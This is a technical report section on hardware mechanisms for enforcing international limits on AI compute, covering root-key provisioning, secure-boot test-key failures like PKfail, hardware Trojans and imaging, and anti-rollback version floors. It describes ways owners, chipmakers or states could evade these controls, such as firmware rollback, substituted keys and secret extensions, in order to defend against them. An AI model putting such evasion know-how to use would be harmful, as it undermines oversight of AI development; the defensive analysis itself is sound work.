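A baseline ruleset guarantees that some computing will always be possible. A chip would fall back to it when its license or policy expired. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights and think it would make majority voting easier for states to accept, since an outvoted state could keep using its chips under the baseline. They doubt the baseline would satisfy a major power that wanted to develop frontier AI.

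The most obvious baseline is to allow small clusters to run without a license, which in the running example might mean up to 64 chips working together. Because 200 such clusters would contain 12,800 chips, more than the 10,000-chip cap, the hardware would also have to limit how fast each cluster could exchange data with outside systems. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that little would be lost by allowing small-scale work, because determined people can nearly always find some unrestricted chips.

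A baseline could also include specific workloads that authorities have signed as permanently safe, such as a common simulation or a finished model with certain safeguards. If the baseline covered most popular models, chips that ran only those models would need no license, and the body could concentrate on developers. But people may not discover everything a model can do until long after its release, when it would be too late to withdraw the approval. A state that could sign such approvals alone could also exempt itself from the rules.

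The main drawback is that nobody can reliably repair a baseline. If an engineer found a way around the limit on outside communication, the chipmaker and the body could publish a fix, but an owner who liked the loophole would not install it, and any power to force the fix on owners could also be used to take the baseline away. Petrie and Aarne call this a major downside. They also point out that a generous baseline leaves little to govern and that a very strict one is hardly better than none.

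Aarne and Petrie think a baseline would be too difficult for early devices but designers could add one later. An ordinary update would not make the baseline permanent, because the next update could remove it. The chip would need spare fuses for that, and the parties could try out the baseline for a year or two before burning them. A cluster limit seems safer to make permanent than a list of approved models, because it needs less code and, if the limit is low, a flaw that doubles it does little harm.

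### Ratchets and other rules about future rules

A ratchet allows rules to become looser but never stricter. Aarne and Petrie point out that a system can have one just by making updates optional, since owners will then install only the updates that give them more freedom. With a ratchet, owners would not have to worry that a future rule might make their chips report to an outside server.

When the policy is a single number, such as a cap, the chip only has to check that the new cap is at least as high as the old one before accepting it. When a policy contains code, the chip would have to determine whether the new program allows everything the old one did, and no general method exists for that.

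A ratchet can also make loopholes permanent. If the first version of the rules fails to block something it should have, fixing it would make the rules stricter, so owners can decline the fix. The body also could not tighten the rules in response to new evidence of danger, or add a licensing requirement to chips that shipped without one.

A ratchet makes more sense when the rules start out very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a major AI incident that convinces governments the danger is real but leaves them unsure how far it extends. New chips might ship with a ban on everything above a moderate amount of computation, and the authorities would add exceptions as they learned what was safe. At first these chips might go only to data centers that run approved models, because almost all the world's existing chips would have no such restrictions. Even then, better algorithms might eventually make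 work below the threshold dangerous, and the ratchet would prevent anyone from lowering the threshold.

Restricting model sharing may encourage updates without forcing them. Newer firmware could block a chip from sharing advanced models with any chip that cannot attest to having that firmware too. An owner could keep the old rules indefinitely, but would lose access to the newest models from updated chips.

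States might prefer a broader limit on future policies, such as a ban on any that favor one country over another. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could define such a ban precisely enough for a chip to enforce. The hardware could reject policies that named individual chips, but it would still accept a policy that slowed down one model of chip, even if nearly all chips of that model were in one country.

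## Verifying that the oversight body's root key was built into the chip

Hardware limits on the oversight body's key offer no protection if the chip holds a different key instead. Whoever controlled that key could sign licenses and cluster cap increases that the chip would accept. The body therefore needs evidence that the factory installed the right root key. Most of that evidence comes from the chipmaker, which is one of the parties that might install the wrong one.

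### From the key ceremony to the factory

At a ceremony watched by delegates from the member states, the body would generate its private and public keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that stores keys. The private key would stay inside the module and its backups. Each delegation could take a copy of the public key home, calculate its SHA-384 hash and publish the result. The hash is only 96 hexadecimal characters long, so comparing it with the hash in a chip would be easy, but finding out which hash is in the chip is much harder.

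The chipmaker could wire the hash into the circuit design as 384 fixed ones and zeros. The foundry, which manufactures the chip, turns the design into photomasks, which are stencils for printing circuits on silicon. Every chip made from one set of masks would have the same hash. The chipmaker could also put the hash in the boot ROM, whose contents usually come from the masks too. Or a test machine could burn the hash into fuses after manufacture.

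| Where the hash goes | Who handles it | How someone could substitute another | When it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Chip designers, mask makers, foundry staff | Change the design file or a mask | When the foundry prints the chip |
| Boot ROM | The same people, plus the ROM's programmers | Change the ROM contents before mask-making | When the foundry prints the chip |
| Fuses | Test engineers at the foundry or a separate testing company | Load a different hash into the test machine | When the test machine locks the fuses |

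OpenTitan burns its root keys into one-time programmable memory. Its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* explains that this lets a company put different keys in different versions of a product, including keys for a customer who wants to act as the chip's creator. An oversight body might see this flexibility as a risk, because a machine that burns the right key into one chip can burn a different key into the next.

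Someone other than the chipmaker could also tamper with the design. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that most companies that design chips no longer own a factory. They send their design files to a foundry, where one employee with access could alter them alone.

### Burning the key into fuses

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how a factory could prepare a chip that contains Caliptra. The chip records its stage of manufacture in fuses, so it can move forward through the stages but never back. An automated test machine, connected to the chip's debug port, does the following:

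1. It moves the chip from its raw state to a test state and checks that the circuits work.
2. It burns in the password-like tokens that later changes of state require, and tests the chip again.
3. It moves the chip to the manufacturing state.
4. It burns the hashes of the signing keys, and has the chip burn in a secret seed for its identity.
5. It asks the chip for a certificate request, which contains the chip's public identity key, and forwards this to a hardware security module. The module checks the request and signs the chip's identity certificate.
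6. It moves the chip to the production state, in which debug access needs a signed authorization.

The fuses are grouped into partitions. Writing a digest into a partition locks it, so nobody can program a different key there afterward.

An attacker would almost certainly have to substitute another key before the machine burned the right hash into the chip. About 192 of the 384 bits in a typical hash are ones, each stored as a burned fuse that nobody can unset. To replace the key afterward, an attacker would need one whose hash also had a 1 in all of those places. A random key has a 2^−192 chance of fitting, so finding one is infeasible. An attacker could still burn extra fuses and ruin the hash, which would make the chip reject the oversight body's files.

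CHIPS Alliance's documents are inconsistent about when the owner's hash, whose slot the oversight body would use, is burned into the chip. The provisioning guide places this step in the manufacturing state, while the fuse map in the architecture draft lists the hash as programmable in the field. An oversight body would need its hash burned in at the factory.

In the guide, the owner's hash also shares a partition with 15 spare slots for the chipmaker's keys. Because a lock covers the whole partition, a chipmaker that wanted to keep its spare slots open would also have to leave the body's hash unlocked. A treaty chip should give the body's hash its own partition.

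OpenTitan burns its keys earlier, in the test state, and locks them at the factory. It has four key slots for each of two signature schemes. For each scheme, one slot holds a test key, which works only during testing or after a customer returns the chip for repair, and the other three hold keys for normal use. Each key has a status of blank, provisioned or revoked. The status fuses stay unlocked so that the company can revoke a key later. Inspectors would have to check who can change that status, because even a correctly installed key stops working once somebody revokes it.

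### What attestation proves

Caliptra's attestation starts with a certificate that its boot ROM issues for the first program it loads. According to CHIPS Alliance, this certificate covers the hashes of the chipmaker's and owner's keys, whether the owner's hash is in fuses, whether debug access is locked, and whether anti-rollback (the check against the version floor) is disabled. The certificate records these values as a single combined hash, so a mismatch with the expected hash shows that at least one value differs, but not which one.

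The key that signs this certificate traces back to the identity key that the chipmaker's certificate authority endorsed in step 5. The evidence is therefore circular, as it is on Nvidia's H100. A valid report shows that the chipmaker has vouched for the device. To conclude that the body's hash is in the fuses, a verifier must also trust that the hardware and boot ROM follow the published design, and the chipmaker is responsible for those too.

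Attestation is still a good check on other parties, such as a smuggler who relabels chips or a testing company that burns in the wrong hash, but it is a weak check on the chipmaker, which could endorse an identity that belongs to no real chip.

Caliptra's open-source design helps a little, since CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use the published circuit descriptions and code unmodified. But the specification does not cover how a company lays the design out on silicon or how the foundry prints it, so no one can confirm that a particular chip matches the published files just by reading them.

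### Letting the oversight body endorse each chip

The body could reduce its reliance on the chipmaker by endorsing the chips itself. Caliptra's certificate format lets both the chipmaker's and the owner's certificate authorities endorse a chip's identity. The body could put its own hardware security module on the production line and sign a second certificate for each chip. A verifier in another country could then rely on the body's certificate to identify genuine chips.

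The body would also need to keep its own list of endorsed chips, because the chipmaker's identity certificate for a chip cannot be renewed and does not expire until the last second of the year 9999.

Such an endorsement is only as reliable as the checks done before it. The identity key depends on the secret seed, not on the signing keys, so a certificate request looks the same whichever hash is in the fuses. The body should therefore wait to approve each request until the chip is in the production state, with its fuses locked, and has passed the body's tests.

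The body should also ask where the seed came from. In Caliptra, the seed can come from the chip, an outside machine, or a combination of both. Anyone who ran the outside machine could keep a copy of a seed it supplied and later sign reports as the chip. A combination seems best if the body supplies the outside part, because the chipmaker would then need to learn both parts to forge a report.

Caliptra also has fuses for "field entropy", extra random data that an owner can add after delivery. This gives the chip a new identity that nobody can derive from a stolen seed alone. An inspector could add the data and endorse the new identity when the chip arrives at a data center. CHIPS Alliance warns that someone who already has the seed could try to register a forged identity during this step, which is a good reason to endorse the identity in person instead of over a network.

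Aarne and Petrie propose much broader oversight of the factories that make guarantee processors. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would always have a representative on site. Staff would have background checks, partly to find links to intelligence agencies. Manufacturing machines could be locked so that they make no other design unless the international body authorizes it. The factory would send chips to randomly chosen testing facilities not run by the manufacturer, and customers would receive a random mix of chips, so that nobody could steer a bad batch to a particular buyer.

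Aarne and Petrie think an attacker would find it extremely difficult to get past all these layers, even with a small number of chips. That seems plausible for a guarantee processor built to an agreed public design. In the reference arrangement, though, the root key is inside the AI chip, so the inspectors would work in some of the world's most advanced factories, among the trade secrets of several competing companies. Foundries would probably resist this. Supervising only the test machines that burn the fuses would be a smaller request and would cover the stage when the key is easiest to change.

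### PKfail and other misplaced test keys

Wrong keys also get into products by mistake. On most personal computers and many servers, a Platform Key in the firmware controls which other keys secure boot will trust. American Megatrends International (AMI), which supplies firmware to computer makers, included a sample Platform Key in its code and apparently expected customers to replace it. Many customers shipped products with the sample key still in place, although its certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK".

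The security company Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found an untrusted Platform Key in more than 10% of them (*PKfail*, 2024). The earliest affected image dated from May 2012 and the latest from June 2024, and Binarly listed almost 850 affected devices. The same key appeared in gaming laptops and server motherboards. At least one of the private keys had leaked in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. Anyone with that key and administrator access to an affected computer could bypass secure boot.

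People had known about the problem since 2016. The number of affected firmware images fell for a few years and then rose again, and Binarly suspects that the industry forgot about it. An automated check introduced in 2019 looked for the words "DO NOT TRUST" but missed keys in compressed files. After the disclosure, the public uploaded 10,095 images to a free checking service, and 791 (7.8%) had an untrusted key (Binarly, 2024). Some of those came from cash machines, medical devices and voting machines.

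The publicity seems to have led manufacturers to stop shipping devices with the test keys. In *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, Matrosov and Pagani (2025), both of Binarly, reported no affected devices among those released in the first months of 2025. For older computers, CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates responses to security flaws, recommends a firmware update. Microsoft and its partners have also released a tool that replaces the test keys.

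Neither remedy would work on a key in fuses. Similar mistakes have reached hardware. Matrosov and Pagani found Supermicro servers whose management controllers ran code signed with a key marked "DO NOT TRUST", and they suspect that the key's public half is in memory that can be written only once. Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guards the key about as well as its production keys, which Matrosov and Pagani dispute. They also report that Google researchers found processors from AMD, which also makes AI chips, using an example key printed in a US government standard. The key let the researchers forge updates to the processors' microcode, the low-level code that defines how instructions behave.

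A computer with a test key starts and runs normally, so ordinary factory testing does not reveal that the chip has the wrong key. The oversight body would have to check the key directly.

### Testing with signed and wrongly signed files

The body could bring its own files to the factory and try them on each finished chip, after the fuses are locked. A suitable set might look like this:

| Signatures on the file | Correct result | What the wrong result would mean |
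|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker and body | Accept | The body's hash is missing or damaged |
| Chipmaker only | Reject | The chip does not need the body's approval |
| Body only | Reject | The chip does not need the chipmaker's approval |
| Chipmaker and a key the body has just invented | Reject | The chip accepts any second signature, perhaps because the slot is blank |
| Chipmaker and the factory's test key | Reject | The test key still works |
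| Chipmaker and body, with one bit of the code changed | Reject | The chip is not checking the code against the signatures |

The file that passes should contain a harmless program, such as one that returns a number chosen by the inspector, because copies may leak. If testing a chip with the full set of files took ten seconds, one machine could test 100,000 chips in about 12 days. The body could therefore test every chip instead of a sample, and would catch nearly any accident like PKfail.

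These tests can't rule out an extra key. A dishonest chipmaker could build a chip that accepted a signature from either the body's key or the chipmaker's own secret key. That chip would pass all six tests, and the inspectors could not find the secret key by guessing. A chip could also contain a hidden modification (a hardware Trojan) that did nothing until triggered, and Dorschel and colleagues note that ordinary functional tests can miss one if its trigger is rare enough. To look for an extra key or a Trojan, inspectors would have to examine the circuits.

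### What imaging can and cannot detect

Chip designers build most of a chip's logic from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job, such as reversing a signal. An inspector can photograph these cells and compare them with the design file. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips made with 28- to 90-nanometer processes. They milled and etched away the silicon from the back, then photographed the lowest layer with a scanning electron microscope.

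The team had no sabotaged chips to test. Instead, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, Moos, who had designed the chips they did have, altered the design files so that they no longer matched the chips. The other researchers then looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were.

They found 37 of the 40 changes: all 16 cells that were on a chip but not in its design file, and 21 of the 24 that Moos had swapped for a different type. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where the team caught half of the swaps. Their software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, including 360 on that chip. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells at 28 nanometers.

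Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same photographs three years later. They compared the positions of vias, which are vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise. With this method, they found every altered cell in the original test, including the three the first team had missed.

It also showed that some cells do different jobs but have their vias in identical positions, so sharper pictures would not help tell them apart. The 28-nanometer cell library had five such pairs, and the 40- and 90-nanometer libraries had one each. Most were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which reverses it.

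Dorschel and colleagues altered the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan also uses. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in the 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so software could bypass secure boot. They did not manufacture the altered processor, but they confirmed from the existing photographs that this kind of inspection would be unlikely to detect the swaps. A chip could therefore contain the right root key and still run code that the body had never signed.

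In the 40-nanometer library, the cell that holds a constant 1 and the cell that holds a constant 0 look the same from the back. If a designer used them to store the hash of the body's key, an inspector could not read the hash from a photograph. In the other three libraries, the two cells usually have different numbers of vias.

If the chipmaker cooperates, the remedy barely affects the chip's area or power use. Dorschel and colleagues told their design software not to use any of the nine cell types in the five matching pairs at 28 nanometers. The chip's area grew by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. A saboteur could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

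An oversight body would face a harder task than either team did. Both studies assumed a trustworthy design file and a dishonest factory. Imaging shows whether a chip matches its design file, so it would miss a secret key that the chipmaker had put in the file. The body would therefore have to review the file too, and chipmakers guard those files closely. Dorschel and colleagues also excluded changes to the silicon's chemical doping, which can alter a circuit without changing its visible layout. Special imaging can reveal some of these changes, but the team expects it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

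Modern AI chips also have much finer features than any chip in these studies. Dorschel and colleagues predict that cells will become even harder to tell apart as they shrink, though they had only one library at 28 nanometers and none below that.

Time is another obstacle. Photographing the 28-nanometer chip, an area of 0.96 square millimeters, took about 36 hours. At that rate, a large AI chip of 800 square millimeters would occupy one microscope for about 30,000 hours, or more than three years. Photographing only Caliptra's small security block would take a day or two, but it would miss sabotage elsewhere, such as in the wire that carries the block's decision to the rest of the chip.

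### How many chips to inspect

This kind of imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can only take a sample. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting about one finished device in 1,000 through extensive testing, and photographing only some of those. If inspectors pick each chip with probability p, they miss any one bad chip with probability 1 − p, and all n bad chips with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of picking at least one is therefore

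1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.001 and 1,000 bad chips, the chance of sampling at least one bad chip is 63%. With 100 bad chips, it falls to 9.5%. Aarne and Petrie give the same formula and the 63% figure, but mislabel the formula as the chance that none is sampled.

To find the rate that would catch a batch of 100 with 95% probability, set (1 − p)^100 equal to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295.

That is about one chip in 34. As a rule of thumb, the rate for 95% is about 3/n for any large batch.

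| Bad chips | Chance of catching one at 1 in 1,000 | Rate needed for 95% | Sample from 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 95% | 95,000 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.95% | about 2,950 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.30% | about 300 |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% | 0.03% | about 30 |

Sampling works well against the violation in the running example. An owner breaking the 10,000-chip cap would need more than 10,000 chips that ignored it, and a sample of about 30 would probably include one. Photographing the security blocks of 30 chips would take one microscope about 45 days, at 36 hours per chip. But catching a batch of 100 such chips would take 12 years of microscope time and destroy nearly 3,000 chips.

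The formula assumes that inspectors recognize every bad chip they examine. If they recognize each one only with probability d, the chance of catching the batch becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^n. At the 50% detection rate for swapped cells on the 28-nanometer chip, inspectors would need to sample twice as many chips, or about 5.9% of the total, to have the same chance of catching a batch of 100.

Even that is optimistic, because it treats each miss as independent. Chips made from the same masks have the same altered cells, so photographing more of them won't reveal an alteration that is invisible on the first, and a visible alteration on one chip exposes them all. Inspectors looking for altered circuits should therefore study a few chips from each set of masks very carefully. A larger sample is more useful against changes that differ from chip to chip, such as a wrong hash in the fuses, but the signed-file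 tests can catch most of those without destroying any chips.

The sample must also be random, and the body should choose the chips itself after the factory has finished them. Otherwise, the factory could offer only good ones. Aarne and Petrie also propose giving randomly chosen devices to independent security researchers, and paying teams, including intelligence agencies, to try to sneak bad chips through the production process.

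Destructive testing of a practical sample can't reliably catch a single bad chip, because a 95% chance of catching it would require destroying 95% of the output. Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model from a protected data center.

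## Preventing a return to old firmware when two parties sign

A chip with the right root keys will accept any file that the matching private keys have ever signed, unless something else stops it. Suppose version 7 of the policy-reading code has a flaw that lets an owner make a cluster look half its real size. The chipmaker and the oversight body both sign version 8, which fixes the flaw. But version 7 still has two valid signatures, and every data center that ran it probably has a copy. An owner who wanted to run 20,000 chips under the 10,000-chip cap could do so by reinstalling version 7, a move engineers call a rollback.

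The usual defense is to include a security version number in each signed firmware image. The chipmaker raises this number only when it fixes a security flaw, so several releases that add features can share one number. The chip stores a minimum version number in fuses and rejects any image with a lower one.

Rollback is especially dangerous when a chipmaker adds licensing to chips it has already sold. Petrie notes in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* that the older firmware has no license check, so an owner who can reload it needs no license. Petrie proposes that owners raise the minimum firmware version their chips accept when they first install the new firmware, with attestation to confirm the change. Every later release also needs thorough testing, because an owner can exploit a flawed one indefinitely on any chip that still accepts it.

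### Caliptra's anti-rollback design

CHIPS Alliance's *Security Version Number (SVN) Anti-Rollback Specification* distinguishes the version number of the running image (the current version) from the lowest number the chip will accept (the minimum version). For example, version 10 might set the minimum at 7. If version 10 crashed, the operator could go back to 9, 8 or 7. Once version 10 had proved reliable, another release could raise the minimum.

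However, the separate minimum applies only to individual programs on the signed list of hashes, which covers the chip's programs other than Caliptra's own firmware. A chipmaker can give these programs their own minimums through an optional table in the firmware of the Manufacturer Control Unit, the processor that handles the fuses. For Caliptra's firmware and the list itself, the minimum rises to the number of the newest image the chip has authenticated, so once the chip has accepted version 10, it will never accept version 9 again.

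The chip stores each floor as a row of fuses, one for each step, so the floor can only rise. A floor of 7 is seven burned fuses, and raising it to 8 means burning one more. If the power fails during a burn, the floor may end up lower than intended but never lower than before, and the chip retries the burn at the next startup.

Fuses sometimes fail, and the usual error-correcting codes do not work here because the code would stop matching as more fuses burned. CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses* recommends storing each step in three fuses instead. The chip counts the step if any of them has burned, since a fuse is much more likely to fail to burn than to burn by itself.

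Only the control unit's boot ROM can burn these fuses, and it does so only when a signed file instructs it to. Malicious code that took over the running firmware therefore couldn't raise a minimum version to block genuine updates. The ROM also rejects any minimum version higher than the current version listed with it, so a release can't make itself too old to run.

Burning one fuse turns off all of this protection, so the chip accepts older images and stops raising its floors. The fuse is meant for development and manufacturing, and CHIPS Alliance says nobody should ever burn it on a production chip. A dishonest chipmaker might do so anyway, but according to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's attestation covers this fuse, the firmware's security version number and the floor, so an inspector could check all three remotely.

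Caliptra also limits what old firmware can do on a chip that still accepts it. The boot ROM derives a chain of secret keys, in which each key comes from the one above it:

K_n = H(K_(n+1)),

where K_n is the key for security version n and H is a one-way function. Version 10 can calculate the keys for version 9 and everything before it, but version 9 cannot work out the key for version 10. If firmware encrypts its records with the key for its own version, an owner who goes back to an older version cannot use it to read the newer records.

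These defenses are meant to stop an attacker who controls how firmware reaches the chip, for example through its flash memory or a boot server. They were not designed for a dispute between the two signers.

### Old and new firmware with old and new policies

With a second signer, policies as well as firmware can go out of date. Suppose the body has replaced policy 3, which set the cap at 10,000 chips, with policy 4, which sets it at 5,000. Both policies have valid signatures, and so do the old and new versions of the code that reads them, so an owner can choose among four combinations of policy and code.

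| Policy-reading code | Policy | Largest cluster an owner could run | Safe? | What would block the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old (version 7, flawed) | Old (policy 3) | 20,000 chips | No | Either floor |
| Old (version 7, flawed) | New (policy 4) | 10,000 chips | No | A firmware floor of 8 |
| New (version 8, fixed) | Old (policy 3) | 10,000 chips | No | A policy floor of 4 |
| New (version 8, fixed) | New (policy 4) | 5,000 chips | Yes | Nothing |

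With only a firmware floor, the fixed code could still enforce a cap that the body had withdrawn. If there were only a policy floor, the flawed code could still read the new cap and then miscount the chips. In this example, either mistake would double the permitted cluster.

Version floors cannot block every unsafe pair of firmware and policy without also blocking some safe ones. If firmware version 8 ignores a line that first appears in policy 5, it is safe with policy 4 but not with policy 5. Raising the firmware floor to 9 would block both pairs, so policies still need a format number.

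### One shared floor or several

In Caliptra, the chipmaker and the owner sign the same header, so they share one security version number and one minimum accepted version. CHIPS Alliance handles the list of other programs in much the same way, with each party's signature covering a single version number.

A shared floor is reasonable when every file needs both signatures, but in the reference arrangement the chipmaker signs ordinary firmware alone and the body signs policies alone. Suppose they shared a floor of 7, and the body raised it to 8 to retire the old cap. The chip would then reject all ordinary firmware numbered 7, even though nothing was wrong with it, until the chipmaker re-signed the same code with a higher number. Either party could stop the chips by raising the floor before the other was ready.

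Intel already sells an FPGA, the Stratix 10, with separate version controls for two signers. According to Intel (2020), the owner can require the chip to check the owner's signature on its firmware as well as Intel's. Signing keys have cancellation IDs, and burning the fuse for an ID makes the chip reject anything that depends on a key with that ID. The chip has one set of these fuses for Intel's signatures and another for the owner's (Intel, 2020).

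Intel's *Updating Firmware Cancellation ID Fuses* gives an example in which canceling Intel IDs 0 to 6 retires all firmware from before version 20.2 of Intel's design software. The owner can cancel an old ID of their own in the same step. Since version 21.1, canceling either party's ID has required a signed certificate. In the procedure that Intel (2023) describes, the owner signs it, so the owner decides when to retire Intel's old firmware.

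OpenTitan also keeps the numbers separate. Its OpenTitan manifest gives the creator's startup code and the owner's first program their own security versions.

The permission table for the reference arrangement already covers the floors for ordinary firmware and policy-reading code. Usage policies need a third:

| Floor | Who may raise it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firmware | Chipmaker | It signs this firmware alone and knows which versions are flawed |
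| Policy-reading code | Both together | Either party could otherwise retire a version that the other relies on |
| Usage policies | Oversight body | It signs the policies alone and decides when one is out of date |

The chip's owner has no say in this table. Commercial products often leave the decision to the owner, who may want to test a new release before giving up the old one. In oneAPI's *Firmware Security Version*, part of a programming interface for managing accelerators, the user installs an image and then chooses to make its version the new minimum. This works if the owner wants to keep attackers out, but an owner who benefits from a flaw in the old version would not raise the minimum.

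Caliptra's optional table could set a separate minimum version for the policy-reading code, but the body would have to check how the chipmaker had configured it. The chip skips all of these separate minimums if the control unit's firmware contains no table, and it skips the minimum for any program that the chipmaker has not linked to a set of fuses. If the chipmaker could sign the control unit's firmware without the body, it could release a version with no table, and no code would then check the burned fuses. The body would need to countersign the table, or the boot ROM would need to block startup when the table is missing.

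Several programs can share one set of fuses in Caliptra, which saves space when they always update together. The policy-reading code should not share fuses with ordinary firmware, because a routine bug fix by the chipmaker could then make the chip reject the code that the oversight body had approved.

### Raising a floor without stranding chips

Suppose the chipmaker has signed versions 7, 8 and 9 of the policy-reading code, and the body has signed only 7 and 8. If the chipmaker could raise the minimum version to 9 by itself, the chip would reject version 8 as too old and version 9 because it lacked the body's signature. The chip would have no usable version until the body signed version 9, and the body might therefore sign it before anyone had finished reading it.

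The body could do the same to the chipmaker. If it had signed a test copy of version 9 that the chipmaker had decided not to release, it could set the floor to 9 and demand the chipmaker's signature.

To avoid this, the floor must never be higher than

max(C ∩ B),

where C is the set of versions the chipmaker has signed, B is the set the body has signed, and C ∩ B is the set that both have signed. In the example, that is 8. The chip cannot know everything that either party has signed. But if it raises the floor only as far as a version it has already started successfully, as it should for any firmware, and that version needed both signatures, the floor can never pass this limit.

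Caliptra comes close to this rule, because its floors rise only when an authenticated image calls for it. But the chip authenticates an image before running it, so if both parties signed a version 9 that crashed, the chip could retire version 8 before anyone discovered the problem. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that nobody can undo a floor raised by mistake, and that recovery takes a new release with a number at least as high. Intel is more cautious and tells Stratix 10 owners to cancel old IDs only after they have completed their firmware updates. An AI chip could do this automatically by waiting until the new version had run for a day and then burning the fuse at the next restart.

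Separate floors can also combine to leave a chip with no usable policy, even when each floor looks reasonable by itself. Suppose the body raises the policy floor to 5, and policy 5 uses a format that only version 9 of the policy-reading code can read. If the body has not yet signed version 9, the chip cannot read any policy recent enough to meet the floor.

Before raising either version floor, the chip should confirm that the code and policy it is running both meet the new floors. That pair has already worked on the chip, so the chip will always have at least one working combination to return to. The owner would need to keep copies of both files, since a backup with only retired versions would be useless after a disk failure.

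A change of signers does not reset the minimum firmware version a chip will accept. CHIPS Alliance specifies that a new owner of a Caliptra chip inherits this minimum, and the same should apply to a successor to the oversight body. Otherwise, every reorganization of the body would let chips run old, flawed firmware again.

### Minimum versions in licenses

A floor prevents an owner from returning to older firmware but does not make the owner upgrade. A chip that has never loaded version 8 still has a floor of 7 or lower, and its owner can keep using version 7 for as long as the chip lasts.

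To prevent a return to old firmware, Petrie and Aarne would put a minimum version number in each license. The chip would compare that number with its own firmware version and would not work if the firmware was too old. If the system only reports on what chips do, Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates are enough, because each report would show which version the chip was running.

An owner can delay updating until the current license runs out, as with a new cap. A chip licensed the day before the body began requiring version 8 could keep running version 7 for about a week under a 6.8-day license, or for three months under a three-month one.

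The delay could be much longer if the license counted clock cycles and had no expiry date. Petrie and Aarne warn that an operator could secretly leave a chip unused and save up its allowance. In the running example, the owner could set aside chips with old firmware and old licenses, wait until everyone else had updated, and then use them for one large training run. Usage reports and expiry dates, which defend against stockpiled licenses, would also help here.

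All states should have about the same deadline for updating their chips' firmware. Aarne and Petrie point out that if chips cannot go back to old firmware, a state could gain an advantage by installing an update late. Once its rivals had updated, it would be the only one still able to break the new rules. If the oversight body raised the minimum firmware version in all new licenses on the same day, no state could delay updating after its last earlier license expired.

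A minimum version set in a license is also easier to correct than one burned into fuses. If an official typed 80 instead of 8, chips would stop as their licenses ran out, but a corrected license would start them again. The body could abuse the minimum by demanding a version the chipmaker had not released, but this would add little to its power because it can already stop chips by withholding licenses.

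The weakness is that the firmware itself has to check the minimum. Version 7 miscounts chips, but it probably still reads licenses correctly and would stop when required to. Firmware that predates licensing would not stop, and neither would a version with a flawed license check. Only a floor enforced by the boot ROM can block those versions. The two methods work best together. The license makes the owner install version 8, the chip raises its floor once version 8 has started successfully, and the floor prevents the owner from going back.

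### Secretly extending an old version

In the flexHEG design, firmware expires unless the approvers renew it. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the approvers extend the current version if the full group could not agree on a new one, so that a single state could not shut down every device by refusing to sign.

If any one approver can sign an extension for old firmware, a state can publicly accept stricter rules while continuing to train models under the old ones. Suppose three states are approvers, and new evidence of danger persuades all three to sign version 8, which has stricter rules. One of them then secretly signs an extension for version 7 and keeps using it in some of its data centers. The firmware on those chips is valid and has not expired, and the chips cannot detect that version 8 exists.

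Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which could work together. The simplest is to require more approvers for an extension. If e of the n approvers must sign it, then e states acting together can extend an old version in secret, while n − e + 1 states can block every extension and hold the system hostage. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier:

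| Signatures needed for an extension, out of three | States needed to extend secretly | States needed to block all extensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

With three approvers, requiring two signatures seems the best compromise, but it would still let two states make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage, for example to force a state to share the benefits of AI or to accept stricter safety rules.

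Another remedy is attestation, in which each chip would report which version it had loaded. Its floor would then stop it from returning to an older one. A state could evade this by claiming that some chips had been lost in transit and sending them to a secret data center. A few dozen missing chips might be believable, but in the running example the state would need more than 5,000 to exceed the new cap, and a loss that large would be hard to explain.

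The third remedy is to control the signing keys. Each approver would keep its private key inside a flexHEG guarantee processor, which would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed and refuse to sign two conflicting files. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research. The main difficulty is probably backup copies of the key. Petrie and Aarne note that proving a party has not signed something would require evidence from every device that holds its key, so a hidden copy would defeat the scheme.

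The reference arrangement has a similar loophole, even though the oversight body is a single signer. Someone who controls the body's license key could issue a favored country licenses with an old minimum firmware version. Because software signs these licenses, no committee would notice a few unusual ones.

The body could have its hardware security module store the highest minimum version it had put in a license and reject any request to sign a lower one. A committee would have to approve any exception, such as correcting a minimum set to 80 by mistake. The rule would have to apply to every module holding the key, including backups and modules in other countries. Chips that had already raised their floors would be safe in any case, so a corrupt official could help only owners who had kept some chips on the old version.

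### How long the fuses last

Each increase in a floor uses up at least one fuse. If the parties raise the floor monthly, 32 fuses last 32/12 ≈ 2.7 years and 128 fuses last 128/12 ≈ 10.7 years. Storing each step in three fuses cuts these times by about two-thirds.

| Fuses | Fuses per step | Steps | Raised monthly | Raised quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32 | 2.7 years | 8 years |
| 32 | 3 | 10 | 10 months | 2.5 years |
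| 128 | 1 | 128 | 10.7 years | 32 years |
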